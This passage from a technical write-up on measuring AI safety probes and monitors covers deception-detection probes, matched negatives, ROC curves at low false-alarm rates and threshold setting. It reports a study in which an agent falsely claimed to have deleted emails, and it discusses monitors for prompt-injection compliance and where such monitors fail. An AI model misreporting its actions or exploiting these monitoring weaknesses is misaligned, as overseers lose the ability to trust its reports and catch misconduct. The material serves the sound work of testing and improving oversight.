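| Medieval peasant | Complete a fact as a 14th-century farmer | 4% instruction-pair, 96% role-play |
| Alien | Complete a fact as a visitor from another planet | Below 36%, both probes |
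| Paraphrase | Reword a character's deceptive answer | Below 36%, both probes |
| Translation | Translate a character's deceptive answer into Spanish | Below 36%, both probes |

If the instruction-pair probe's hit rate were still 86.7 per cent in these tests, a false-alarm rate of 87 per cent would lower its d′ from 3.4 to zero.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes detect role-play framing, false information or a connection with the topic of deception, rather than the intention to deceive. The translation prompts describe characters who plan to lie, and one mentions the possible punishment, but the rates are still low, so the topic alone isn't enough to set off either probe reliably. Translations and paraphrases tend to come with remarks such as "This translation maintains the same tone". The software averaged the score over the whole answer, so these harmless remarks may have diluted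 it. A recital has no such remarks to dilute the score, because the made-up excuse is the entire answer.

The alien condition is a weaker test than it seems, because some of the alien's answers are true. In the published example, it correctly names Russia as the largest country. Gupta and colleagues also included the ends of the answers, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had left out when training the instruction-pair probe, so a completed falsehood could affect the score in a way it couldn't in training. Gupta and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other probes, training data or models.

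### Should a role-played falsehood count as a lie?

One reply to these tests is that many of the "honest" answers are false, and a good detector should flag them. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. Under this definition, a model that denies the Moon landing while playing a conspiracy theorist is lying. They define it this way because the user receives the same false information regardless of why the model produced it.

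This definition turns many of the false alarms into hits, but the instruction-pair probe still makes errors under it. The probe flags wrong answers in a game and almost none of the peasant's answers, so it misses the peasant's lies if role-played falsehoods count as lies, and raises false alarms on the game if they don't. The recitals also remain false alarms, since an assistant has no belief about whether an imaginary student's grandmother had surgery. The probe may instead respond to instructions to say something untrue, which the game gives and the peasant's prompt doesn't. This explanation is simpler and fits how the probe was made.

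Von Klinski and colleagues also tested the probes under their own definition. They collected 8,916 answers to factual questions from three models, which responded both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a phrenologist. At first, the true answers followed the assistant's prompt and the false answers followed a character's prompt, so a probe could do well by detecting which prompt was used. To prevent this, they put both answers after the character's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

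| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Format test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Matching the prompt lowers the d′ of the instruction-pair probe from 1.54 to −0.22 and that of the role-play probe from 2.21 to 1.29. The "Are you a helpful AI?" probe detected sleeper agents with an AUROC of 0.993, but here it is close to chance even when the prompts differ. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe looks like an exception because its developers had reversed its sign based on earlier test results. Without the reversal, its values would be 0.804, 0.345 and 0.044, much like those of the other probes.

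The format test suggests why some probes tend to score true answers as more deceptive than false ones. Its prompt asks for a sum such as 7 + 6 and tells the model to answer in square brackets. The correct answer is given in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong answer in square brackets, "[11]". Most of the probes score the correct answer as more deceptive, so they apparently respond to disobedience. A true answer also disobeys the prompt when the model has been told to play a flat-earther.

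Matching the prompts removed one difference between true and false answers but left two others that favor the false answer: the true answer disobeys the prompt, and the model is less likely to give it. The same-prompt results therefore reflect both a lack of sensitivity to truth and a response to something else.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on labelled true and false statements, including cases in which the prompt demands a wrong answer, so that truth and obedience no longer coincide in the training data. They expected perfect scores on the format test because they had designed the training data for it, so the score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the format test and two similar tests but had an AUROC of only 0.171 on the characters with the same prompt.

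### Measuring false alarms by distance

Negatives range from easy to hard, and for some concepts we can measure the steps in between. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, did this for claims about where someone took a photograph. In their test, GeoVerify, they give a model a street photograph and the name of a place, and ask it directly whether the photograph was taken within 150 metres of that place. A delivery company might ask this about a driver's photograph. The negatives are decoys, real places between 150 metres and 6 kilometres away, sorted into five distance bands.

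Where possible, they matched each decoy with a true place that people name about as often when saying where they are. Without this matching, a model could reject "a famous museum" merely because the photograph shows no museum. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the d′ and c they report.

| Distance of decoy | All five models: d′ | F | Gemini-3.6-flash: d′ | F | Claude-opus-5: d′ | F |
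|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15–0.3 km | 0.33 | 58% | 0.68 | 79% | 0.32 | 35% |
| 0.3–0.7 km | 0.65 | 45% | 1.61 | 45% | 0.75 | 21% |
| 0.7–1.5 km | 0.87 | 36% | 2.16 | 25% | 1.24 | 9% |
| 1.5–3 km | 1.03 | 30% | 2.34 | 19% | 1.44 | 7% |
| 3–6 km | 1.20 | 25% | 2.36 | 19% | 1.95 | 2% |

Gemini's d′ is 2.36 or 0.68 depending on the decoys, and the lower value applies to a driver who stops one street away. The nearest band is hard partly because of the definition. A place 140 metres away counts as a positive and one 160 metres away as a negative, and no model could reliably tell the two apart using a photograph.

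Zhang and Wang summarise each curve with a discrimination radius, the nearest band in which d′ reaches 1. This band is 0.3–0.7 kilometres for Gemini and 0.7–1.5 kilometres for Claude-opus-5. Claude-haiku-4-5 doesn't reach a d′ of 1 in any band.

To check that the models were using the photographs, they also replaced each one with a photograph from another continent. False alarms fell from 37.7 to 5.0 per cent overall, and to zero with a plain grey image. But Claude-haiku-4-5 still accepted 18.1 per cent of the claims with a photograph from the wrong continent, so its answers probably depend heavily on the place name.

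### Building matched negatives for a safety concept

A developer can grade negative examples for a safety concept by how much they share with a real case. For a probe that detects requests to trick someone into revealing a password, a real case might be "Write an email that will trick my colleague into revealing her password."

| What the negative shares with the real case | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Suggest a recipe for lentil soup." |
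| The topic | "How long should a password be?" |
| The topic and the telling words | "In this game, how do I trick the guard into revealing his password?" |
| The topic, the words and the form of the request | "Write a sample email that tricks people into revealing passwords, with the warning signs marked, for staff training." |

The video game is a realistic source of false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives examples in which most of the probes it compared flagged harmless talk about game strategy because it contained high-risk keywords. If the developer scores every row with the same threshold, the results form a curve like the one for GeoVerify and show how close a harmless request can come to a harmful one before false alarms become common.

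Writing the last row requires deciding where the concept ends. In their checklist, Gupta and colleagues recommend listing near misses and lookalikes that the definition excludes, along with two to five other explanations for a high score. For the password probe, these explanations might be the word "trick", a request for an email, or a mention of a colleague. Each explanation suggests a set of negatives that have the suspected feature but not the concept. People who haven't seen the probe's scores should label the cases. Where they disagree about the definition, as with role-played falsehoods, the developer can report results under both versions.

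*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) uses matched pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request that share a topic and a similar form but ask for different actions. It points out that the user's role, the target and the authorisation can also decide whether help is appropriate. Some of this information may not be in the text. If two users send the same request and only one has the company's permission, a probe given only the request cannot tell them apart, so the developer has to supply more context.

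Probes tested on pairs of harmful and harmless requests need to be measured both within pairs and across them, because a probe can rank the members of each pair correctly and still fail with a single threshold. Suppose the topic adds the same amount to both scores in a pair, and this amount varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1.5. The remaining noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, and harmful intent adds 1. The harmful request then scores higher in 92 per cent of pairs, but a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one only 67 per cent of the time. The 67 per cent is the relevant figure in use, because requests don't arrive in pairs. The 92 per cent shows that the scores contain information about intent and that correcting for the topic could help.

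The true answers after a flat-earther's prompt show that matching one feature can leave another reversed. It is safer to include every combination of the features. For the arithmetic test, this would mean using "[13]", "(13)", "[11]" and "(11)", so that half the true answers and half the false ones follow the required format. The developer can then measure separately how much truth and obedience to the format change the score. The developer can also test the finished set with a simple classifier that uses only length and word counts. If it can separate the positives from the matched negatives, the probe might be using the same cues.

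For images, software can help find plausible negatives. *ORIC* (2025) uses CLIP to choose objects that are absent from a picture but score highly for it, and asks other models whether those objects are there. These questions are harder than POPE's. A developer testing a CLIP probe should choose the negatives with a different model, or by hand, because selecting the pictures that CLIP scores too highly would guarantee a high false-alarm rate.

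## What the ROC curve shows when few false alarms are allowed

Even when the negatives are well chosen, someone has to decide how many false alarms to tolerate, and a monitor that runs all day can usually be allowed very few. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which tests detectors of attacks on industrial plants, gives an example. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1 per cent means about three. Operators can't work out from the AUROC alone what share of real attacks they would catch at either rate.

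### Drawing the curve

To draw an ROC curve, we sort the test cases by score and lower the threshold past them one at a time, starting above the highest. Each positive moves the curve one step up, and each negative moves it one step right. Suppose a test has four pictures with a weapon (W) and five without (N), ranked from highest score to lowest as W W N W N N W N N. The curve rises to a hit rate of 50 per cent, moves right to a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, rises to a hit rate of 75 per cent, and so on to the top right corner. The area under the curve is 0.80, which equals the share of pairs of one W and one N in which the W scores higher (16 of 20).

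The area under the curve is also the average hit rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100 per cent, with every rate weighted equally (Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues, 2020, *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*). If a monitor may flag at most 1 per cent of harmless cases, 99 per cent of the weight is on operating points that it will never use.

Two probes with the same area can therefore detect very different shares of weapons when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose a weapon probe ranks pictures perfectly, except that it scores the 5 per cent of harmless pictures that show toy guns above every real weapon. Its AUROC is 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent it detects no weapons. Suppose another probe scores 90 per cent of weapons above every harmless picture but ranks the other 10 per cent, which are mostly hidden, no better than chance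 against harmless pictures. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but it detects 90 per cent of weapons with no false alarms.

The number of negatives in a test set limits how much of the left edge of the ROC curve we can see. With five negatives, the lowest false-alarm rate above zero is 20 per cent. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives no hit rate at 1 per cent false alarms for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives, because no threshold could produce that false-alarm rate.

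### A Gaussian benchmark

If both score distributions are normal with equal widths, the AUROC fixes the whole curve. Rearranging the formula for d′ gives the hit rate at any false-alarm rate:

H = Φ(d′ + z(F))

An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a d′ of √2 · z(0.95), or 2.33. At a false-alarm rate F of 1 per cent, z(F) is −2.33, so the hit rate H is Φ(0), or 50 per cent. At 5 per cent, z(F) is −1.64, so H is Φ(0.68), or 75 per cent. The table shows the hit rates for other values.

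| AUROC | d′ | H at F = 0.1% | H at F = 1% | H at F = 5% | H at F = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 10% | 30% | 57% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 22% | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| 0.98 | 2.90 | 43% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 58% | 83% | 95% | 98% |

The AUROC is still useful for checking whether a detector has any signal. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes an oracle that answered questions about whether a model was being sycophantic. Its accuracy was 50 per cent because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. A new threshold would improve its accuracy, but on the benchmark an AUROC of 0.83 corresponds to a hit rate of only 16 per cent at 1 per cent false alarms.

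When the widths differ, the same AUROC can come with better or worse hit rates. Let the "present" curve again have a mean of m and a standard deviation of σ, with the "absent" curve at 0 and 1. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives the area as

AUROC = Φ(m/√(1 + σ²))

We can hold this at 0.95 and vary σ.

| σ | m | H at F = 0.1% | H at F = 1% | H at F = 5% |
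|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.98 | 5% | 30% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 22% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 2.97 | 47% | 67% | 81% |

A wide "present" curve helps at a strict threshold because some positives score far above nearly all the negatives. The small language models Cacioli tested had wide "present" curves in every condition. When the negatives vary more than the positives, a strict threshold has to be set above the negatives' long upper tail, so it misses most of the positives.

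A few lookalikes among the negatives can also produce a heavy tail. Suppose a probe has a d′ of 3 against ordinary pictures, which gives an AUROC of 0.983 and a hit rate of 75 per cent at 1 per cent false alarms. If 2 per cent of the harmless pictures are toy guns that score just like real ones, the AUROC falls only to 0.973. But the hit rate drops to 45 per cent, because the toy guns account for most of the permitted false alarms. The benchmark hit rate for an AUROC of 0.973 is 66 per cent.

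### Measures for the left edge

A direct solution is to report the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1 per cent. Another is the partial area, which adds up the hit rate only as far as some limit β:

partial area = ∫₀^β H dF

Dividing by β gives the average hit rate over that range. For the equal-variance curve with an AUROC of 0.95, the partial area up to 5 per cent is 0.030, an average hit rate of 60 per cent. *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* gives a standardised version that is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one:

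½ · [1 + (partial area − β²/2)/(β − β²/2)]

In this example, it is 0.80.

The partial area depends on more of the data than a single point on the curve does, but it averages over thresholds that the monitor won't use. Choosing between the partial area and a single point can change the conclusion. Carrington and colleagues cite a comparison of CT scans read with and without the patient's history, in which the two ROC curves differed significantly at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent but not over the range from 0 to 10 per cent.

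It also matters whether researchers set the threshold before the test or on the test data itself. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, compare detectors that stop an image generator before it finishes an unsafe picture. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, their own detector, trained on labelled examples, caught an average of 92 to 96 per cent of unsafe requests, depending on the generator, while a classifier that read only the prompt caught 25 per cent. To match the detectors at 5 per cent, they set each threshold on the same 300 harmless prompts they used for the test. This makes the comparison fair, but a developer can't set a threshold on cases that haven't arrived yet. Even if new prompts are similar, 15 false alarms in 300 are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 8 per cent.

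### AgentDecept

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between the area under the ROC curve and the hit rate. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and added pressures such as a conflicting notice from an employer or a corrupted file. An AI judge compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

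Three linear probes were trained on the activations of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. One detects explicit false claims, and the other two detect concealment and evasive wording. Each probe's score for a run was its highest score on any token in the agent's text. The test for false claims had 37 positive runs and 295 negative ones, all from Gemini models. The combined detector in the table flags a run when any of the three scores passes its probe's threshold.

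| False alarms allowed | False claims (AUROC 0.979) | Gaussian benchmark | Combined detector (AUROC 0.943) | Gaussian benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 71% | 17.9% | 46% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 79% | 35.9% | 57% |
| 5% | 100% | 89% | 74.4% | 72% |

The probe for false claims detected 7 of the 37 positive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 21 at 2 per cent and all 37 at 5 per cent. The hit rate would rise this steeply if the positive runs had similar scores and a few harmless turns scored just as high. With only 37 positives, the 95 per cent interval for the hit rate at 1 per cent is wide, from about 8 to 35 per cent, but even its upper end is far below the benchmark.

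The comparison with the benchmark is rough because Zhang and colleagues counted hits per run but false alarms per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns. The false-alarm rate per run is probably higher than the table shows, which would make the shortfall at 1 per cent larger.

### Gao's tests with thresholds fixed in advance

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors at thresholds chosen before the test. For each monitor, Gao used a separate set of harmless cases to choose thresholds that should, with 95 per cent confidence, keep false alarms within a budget of 5 or 10 per cent. Gao also decided beforehand that a useful monitor should find at least 80 per cent of the positives at both budgets. There were four settings:

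- Recognising high-stakes requests, such as those about a medical emergency.
- Predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, before it wrote anything.
- Predicting whether an agent would carry out an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool's output, using a test called AgentDojo. The agent attempted each case ten times.
- Predicting whether an agent working in a web browser would fail its task, using a test called ST-WebAgentBench.

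In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used only the visible text, a probe on the activations, and a combination of both.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | F, 5% budget | H, 5% budget | F, 10% budget | H, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.7% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
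| Refusal | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| | Both | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| | Both | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| | Activations, average of tokens | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
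| Browser | Text | 0.850 | – | – | – | – |
| | Activations | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |
| | Both | 0.871 | – | – | – | – |

No monitor reached a hit rate of 80 per cent at either false-alarm budget, but the reasons differ. For high-stakes requests, the combined monitor's AUROC of 0.957 predicts a hit rate of about 78 per cent at 5 per cent false alarms, but it reached 64.2 per cent. Its actual false-alarm rate was only 0.7 per cent, at which the benchmark predicts 48 per cent, so the monitor did better than its AUROC suggests. It lost hits because its threshold was too strict. Gao had only 69 harmless requests for calibration, so the threshold had to be set at the highest of their scores to meet the confidence requirement. The combined refusal monitor also beat the benchmark at the 5 per cent budget, with a hit rate of 72 per cent against a predicted 57 per cent at its actual false-alarm rate.

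The AgentDojo results are much worse. The monitor that averaged activations over all tokens had an AUROC of 0.922, yet with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate allowed, it found none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction at least once. No case passed the threshold, so it raised no false alarms either. The AUROC and the hit rate differ so much partly because the AUROC compares single attempts while the hit rate counts cases. For the last-token monitor, Gao reports a per-case AUROC of only 0.803. With a 10 per cent rate allowed, that monitor raised almost twice as many false alarms as planned, probably because the test cases differed from the calibration cases.

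With the false-alarm rate limited to 5 per cent, adding activations to the text monitor raised the hit rate by 26 percentage points for high-stakes requests (95 per cent interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). At a 10 per cent limit, the gains were 8 points (−2 to 22) and 4 points (1 to 7). The gains were larger at the stricter limit, an advantage that is hard to see in the AUROCs, which differ by only 0.02 for high-stakes requests. Adding activations didn't help in AgentDojo.

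Gao points out that a model calculates its activations from the text, so an ideal reader of the same text could work out anything they contain. The gains show only that the probes were better than these particular text monitors. The monitor for high-stakes requests was a simple word-based classifier, while the monitors for refusals and AgentDojo also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

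Gao also trained a refusal probe to maximise the partial area under the ROC curve up to a 10 per cent false-alarm rate. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 per cent limit its hit rate rose from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7 to 6.7 per cent. Choosing between the two probes by AUROC would therefore have meant picking the worse one for that limit. However, Gao had already seen the test results and calls the experiment exploratory. A separate version trained for a 5 per cent limit lowered the hit rate from 71.9 to 57.4 per cent, so this kind of training doesn't reliably help.

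The browser setting had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, while Gao's method needed at least 29 for the 10 per cent false-alarm budget and 59 for the 5 per cent budget. Gao therefore set no threshold and reported no hit rates there. AgentDojo had 38 positive cases, two fewer than Gao's planned minimum, and with that many cases zero hits are compatible with a true hit rate of up to about 9 per cent. Both agent settings used a single 7-billion-parameter model. These results are good evidence that a high AUROC isn't enough, but they can't show how often activation monitors fail in general.

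### Counting false alarms per task

A false-alarm rate is always a rate per something, such as a picture, a turn or a whole task. If a harmless task gives the monitor n independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability p, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The false-alarm rate per task is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5 per cent and independent chances, the share of harmless tasks that set off at least one false alarm is 23 per cent for five chances, 40 per cent for ten and 64 per cent for twenty. The chances may not be independent. If the same harmless tasks set off the monitor at every step, the share stays at p. If the false alarms never fall on the same task, it rises to np or 100 per cent, whichever is lower, where n is the number of chances.

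To keep the false-alarm rate per task at 5 per cent over ten independent steps, a developer would have to lower the rate per step to 0.5 per cent. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would then detect the concept in a single step 40 per cent of the time instead of 75 per cent. This may not matter if the concept is present throughout the task, because the probe has ten chances to detect it. It matters most when the concept appears only briefly, such as in one command that copies a database.

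Gao's results fit this pattern. When only the first attempt at each AgentDojo case was counted, the text monitor found 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5 per cent false-alarm budget. With all ten attempts and a new, stricter threshold, it found 2 of 38. The numbers are small and the set of positive cases also changed, so the threshold may not explain the whole drop.

In AgentDecept, false alarms seem to have clustered in a small share of the harmless runs. If the 16 turns of an average run were independent, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per turn would produce false alarms in 28 per cent of harmless runs. The hit rate was 56.8 per cent at that threshold and can't have been higher at stricter ones, so an AUROC of 0.979 limits how many false alarms there can have been. If Zhang and colleagues calculated the AUROC over whole runs, as their counts suggest, at most about 5 per cent of the harmless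 runs can have passed the threshold.

Separate filters may overlap much less. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four image filters on 1.5 million real photographs. Individually, the filters flagged 0.94, 1.18, 1.07 and 3.38 per cent of the photographs, and 6.1 per cent were flagged by at least one filter. If the filters were independent, that combined rate would have been 6.4 per cent. Some of the flagged photographs were presumably unsafe, so these aren't pure false-alarm rates, but they show how quickly flags can accumulate across filters.

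The same calculation applies to a filter with many concept prompts, such as the Stable Diffusion safety checker, which has 17. If false alarms for different concepts are independent, each concept can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.06 per cent to keep the total at 1 per cent. A prompt with an AUROC of 0.95 would then detect 18 per cent of the pictures that show its concept, compared with 50 per cent if it were the only prompt.

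Requiring two filters to agree reduces the number of flags. Friedrich and colleagues also ran three other filters on 7.8 million generated images that one filter had passed. At least one of the three flagged 14.7 per cent of the images, but two or more agreed on only 1.0 per cent. Requiring agreement would be a poor rule for the 17 concepts, though, because a picture that shows only one of them should still count as unsafe.

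### What carries over to text-prompted probes

AgentDecept and Gao's tests used probes trained on labelled examples, so we can't assume that text-prompted probes would have the same hit rates. The formulas also apply to text-prompted probes, because they need only scores. On the Gaussian benchmark, the sleeper-agent probe built from one question, with an AUROC of 0.993, would find 87 per cent of the dangerous prompts at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. At the same false-alarm rate, the evaluation-awareness probe built from 16 pairs would find about 6 per cent at an AUROC of 0.7.

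The benchmark is probably too optimistic for many text-prompted probes, because harmless cases that share the concept's usual setting or wording form an upper tail of scores that uses up the few false alarms allowed. A developer can check this by inspecting the highest-scoring harmless cases. If nearly all of them are toy guns, a better prompt or a correction for the background may raise the hit rate at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate far more than it raises the AUROC.

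Direct questions that return only a few possible scores also limit how low the false-alarm rate can go. Suppose a model rates the danger of each message from 0 to 10 and gives 3 per cent of harmless messages a 10. Any threshold that flags any messages will then flag at least 3 per cent of the harmless ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls this a saturation floor. A plain yes or no has only one useful operating point unless the developer can read the probabilities behind the answer. For LLaVA on the popular split of POPE, the false-alarm rate at that point was 18 per cent.

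Measuring the left edge of the ROC curve, where false alarms are rare, takes many more harmless cases than measuring the AUROC. If a probe raises ten false alarms on 1,000 harmless cases, the 95 per cent interval for its false-alarm rate is roughly 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. Harmless cases are usually easy to collect, but positive cases may not be. With only 50 positives, a measured hit rate of 50 per cent is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

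## Setting a threshold and keeping it valid

A developer who has measured a probe's ROC curve still has to choose a threshold, which corresponds to one point on the curve. The best choice depends on how common the concept is in use and how serious each kind of mistake is. Without these figures, the developer can instead limit the false-alarm rate, which takes only harmless cases to measure. Either way, the threshold can become wrong when the users or the model change.

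### Base rates and costs

Suppose a hit is worth V_H and a correct rejection V_CR, while a miss costs C_M and a false alarm C_FA, all positive numbers in the same unit. Landy finds the best rule by comparing the average gain from each decision about a case with score x:

gain from flagging = P(present|x)·V_H − P(absent|x)·C_FA

gain from passing = P(absent|x)·V_CR − P(present|x)·C_M

Flagging is better when the odds P(present|x)/P(absent|x) are above (V_CR + C_FA)/(V_H + C_M). By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the likelihood ratio (the height of the "present" curve at x divided by the height of the "absent" curve) multiplied by the odds before anyone has seen the score. The detector should therefore flag a case when the likelihood ratio is at least

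β = [P(absent)/P(present)] × [(V_CR + C_FA)/(V_H + C_M)]

P(present) is the base rate, and P(absent) is one minus the base rate. If both curves are normal and equally wide, this puts the threshold at

t = d′/2 + ln β/d′

in standard deviations above the mean of the "absent" curve.

The table applies these formulas to a probe with a d′ of 2.33 (an AUROC of 0.95) and a concept that occurs in one case in 1,000. It includes only the penalties for mistakes, so V_H and V_CR are zero.

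| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | t | F | H | Hits per million cases | False alarms per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 4.13 | 0.002% | 3.6% | 36 | 18 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 3.14 | 0.08% | 21% | 209 | 840 |
| 100 | 9.99 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 57% | 570 | 15,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.16 | 12% | 88% | 878 | 122,000 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold flags almost nothing and misses 964 of the 1,000 positives in a million cases. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold flags 57 per cent of positives and 1.6 per cent of harmless cases. Without a probe, all 1,000 positives would be missed, which is as bad as 100,000 false alarms. The probe reduces the total harm to the equivalent of about 59,000 false alarms.

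A weak probe may hardly be worth using for a rare concept. If d′ is 1 and a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the best threshold finds only 3.6 per cent of positives and reduces the weighted total of errors by about 1 per cent. Dividing ln β by a small d′ moves the threshold far into the tail, where few positives remain.

If a concept becomes ten times rarer but a miss becomes ten times as harmful, the two changes roughly cancel out and the threshold hardly changes. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners, who should be strict about what counts as a weapon because weapons are rare, but lenient because missing one could be disastrous. The evidence suggests that people choose poor criteria when the base rate is far from 50 per cent. In Laubrock's tests, language models also adjusted badly to a base rate stated in the prompt, so it is safer to account for the base rate when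 setting a threshold on the model's margin.

The formula's inputs are hard to estimate, because developers rarely know how many of their users are planning a cyberattack, and the harm from a missed attack is hard to compare with the annoyance of a student whose request is refused. If the estimate of β is wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold in the example moves by about one standard deviation, which could raise the false-alarm rate from 1.6 to 12 per cent.

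### How Google DeepMind chose a threshold

Kramár and colleagues gave each kind of mistake a weight instead of estimating base rates and costs separately. In January 2026 they reported that they had set the thresholds of their cyberattack probes by minimising

Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

on validation data, where each error is the rate of mistakes on one set of prompts. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50 and misses a weight of 5. False alarms on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, had a weight of 2. An example of a hard negative is a question about how hackers broke into a company in 2017. Kramár and colleagues wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary prompts but could accept occasional ones on security questions.

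Their list of datasets, however, shows validation sets only for ordinary prompts and short attacks. The weight of 2 therefore affected the finished probes' scores but not their thresholds. With the other two weights, the best threshold minimises 50F + 5(1 − H), which means flagging a case when its likelihood ratio is at least 10, close to the β of 9.99 in the table. These weights would suit a base rate of 1 in 1,000 if a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, or 1 in 10,000 if it is 1,000 times as bad.

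Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, which gives β = 50. They raised the weight to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. The table shows the effect on one of their probes.

| | Weight of 1 (β = 50) | Weight of 5 (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary prompts | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| False alarms, short security questions | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| Misses, short attacks | 17.6% | 11.4% |
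| Misses, attacks over several turns | 41.3% | 32.1% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten as stories | 69.8% | 50.6% |

On ordinary prompts and short attacks, the probe has a d′ of 3.99 and a c of +1.07 with the first weight, and a d′ of 3.78 and a c of +0.68 with the second. Changing the weight mostly changes the criterion, c. The best c is ln β/d′, which is 0.98 for the first weight and 0.61 for the second, so both thresholds are close to optimal, even though Kramár and colleagues deliberately used validation prompts unrelated to coding and test prompts that were all about coding.

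They could choose a threshold this way because they had a set of labelled attacks to count misses on, but the developer of a zero-shot probe may not have one.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good threshold can produce mostly wrong flags. The share of flags that are correct is called precision. If π is the base rate,

precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe has a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In a million requests, it flags 50 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 50/10,049, or about 0.5 per cent. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same probe would have a precision of 98 per cent.

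We can also divide correct flags by wrong ones, which gives

correct flags / wrong flags = [π/(1 − π)] × H/F

In this example, H/F is 50, so a flag raises the probability that a request is harmful about 50-fold, but from only 0.01 per cent. For half the flags to be correct at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.005 per cent, which requires a d′ of about 3.9 on the Gaussian benchmark.

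Whether a precision of 0.5 per cent is acceptable depends on what a flag does. If a flag blocks the user, the system turns away about 200 innocent people for each harmful request it stops. If a flag only starts a slower and more accurate check, the probe has reduced the number of requests to check by 99 per cent and kept half the harmful ones. If the second check has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and its errors are independent of the probe's, the final precision is 31 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because a harmless request that resembles an attack may trigger both checks.

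Kramár and colleagues tested such a system, which they call a cascade. It passes requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt. A cascade that used about a fiftieth of the computation of Flash alone had a lower error on their weighted measure. The lowest error came from sending about 8 per cent of requests to Flash, although many of the differences between systems could be due to chance.

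### Fixing a false-alarm budget

A developer with no positive examples can still decide how many false alarms to tolerate. The procedure is to score a calibration set of harmless cases and put the threshold at the score that only the permitted share of them exceeds. If α is the budget and C the calibration set, the threshold is

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C})

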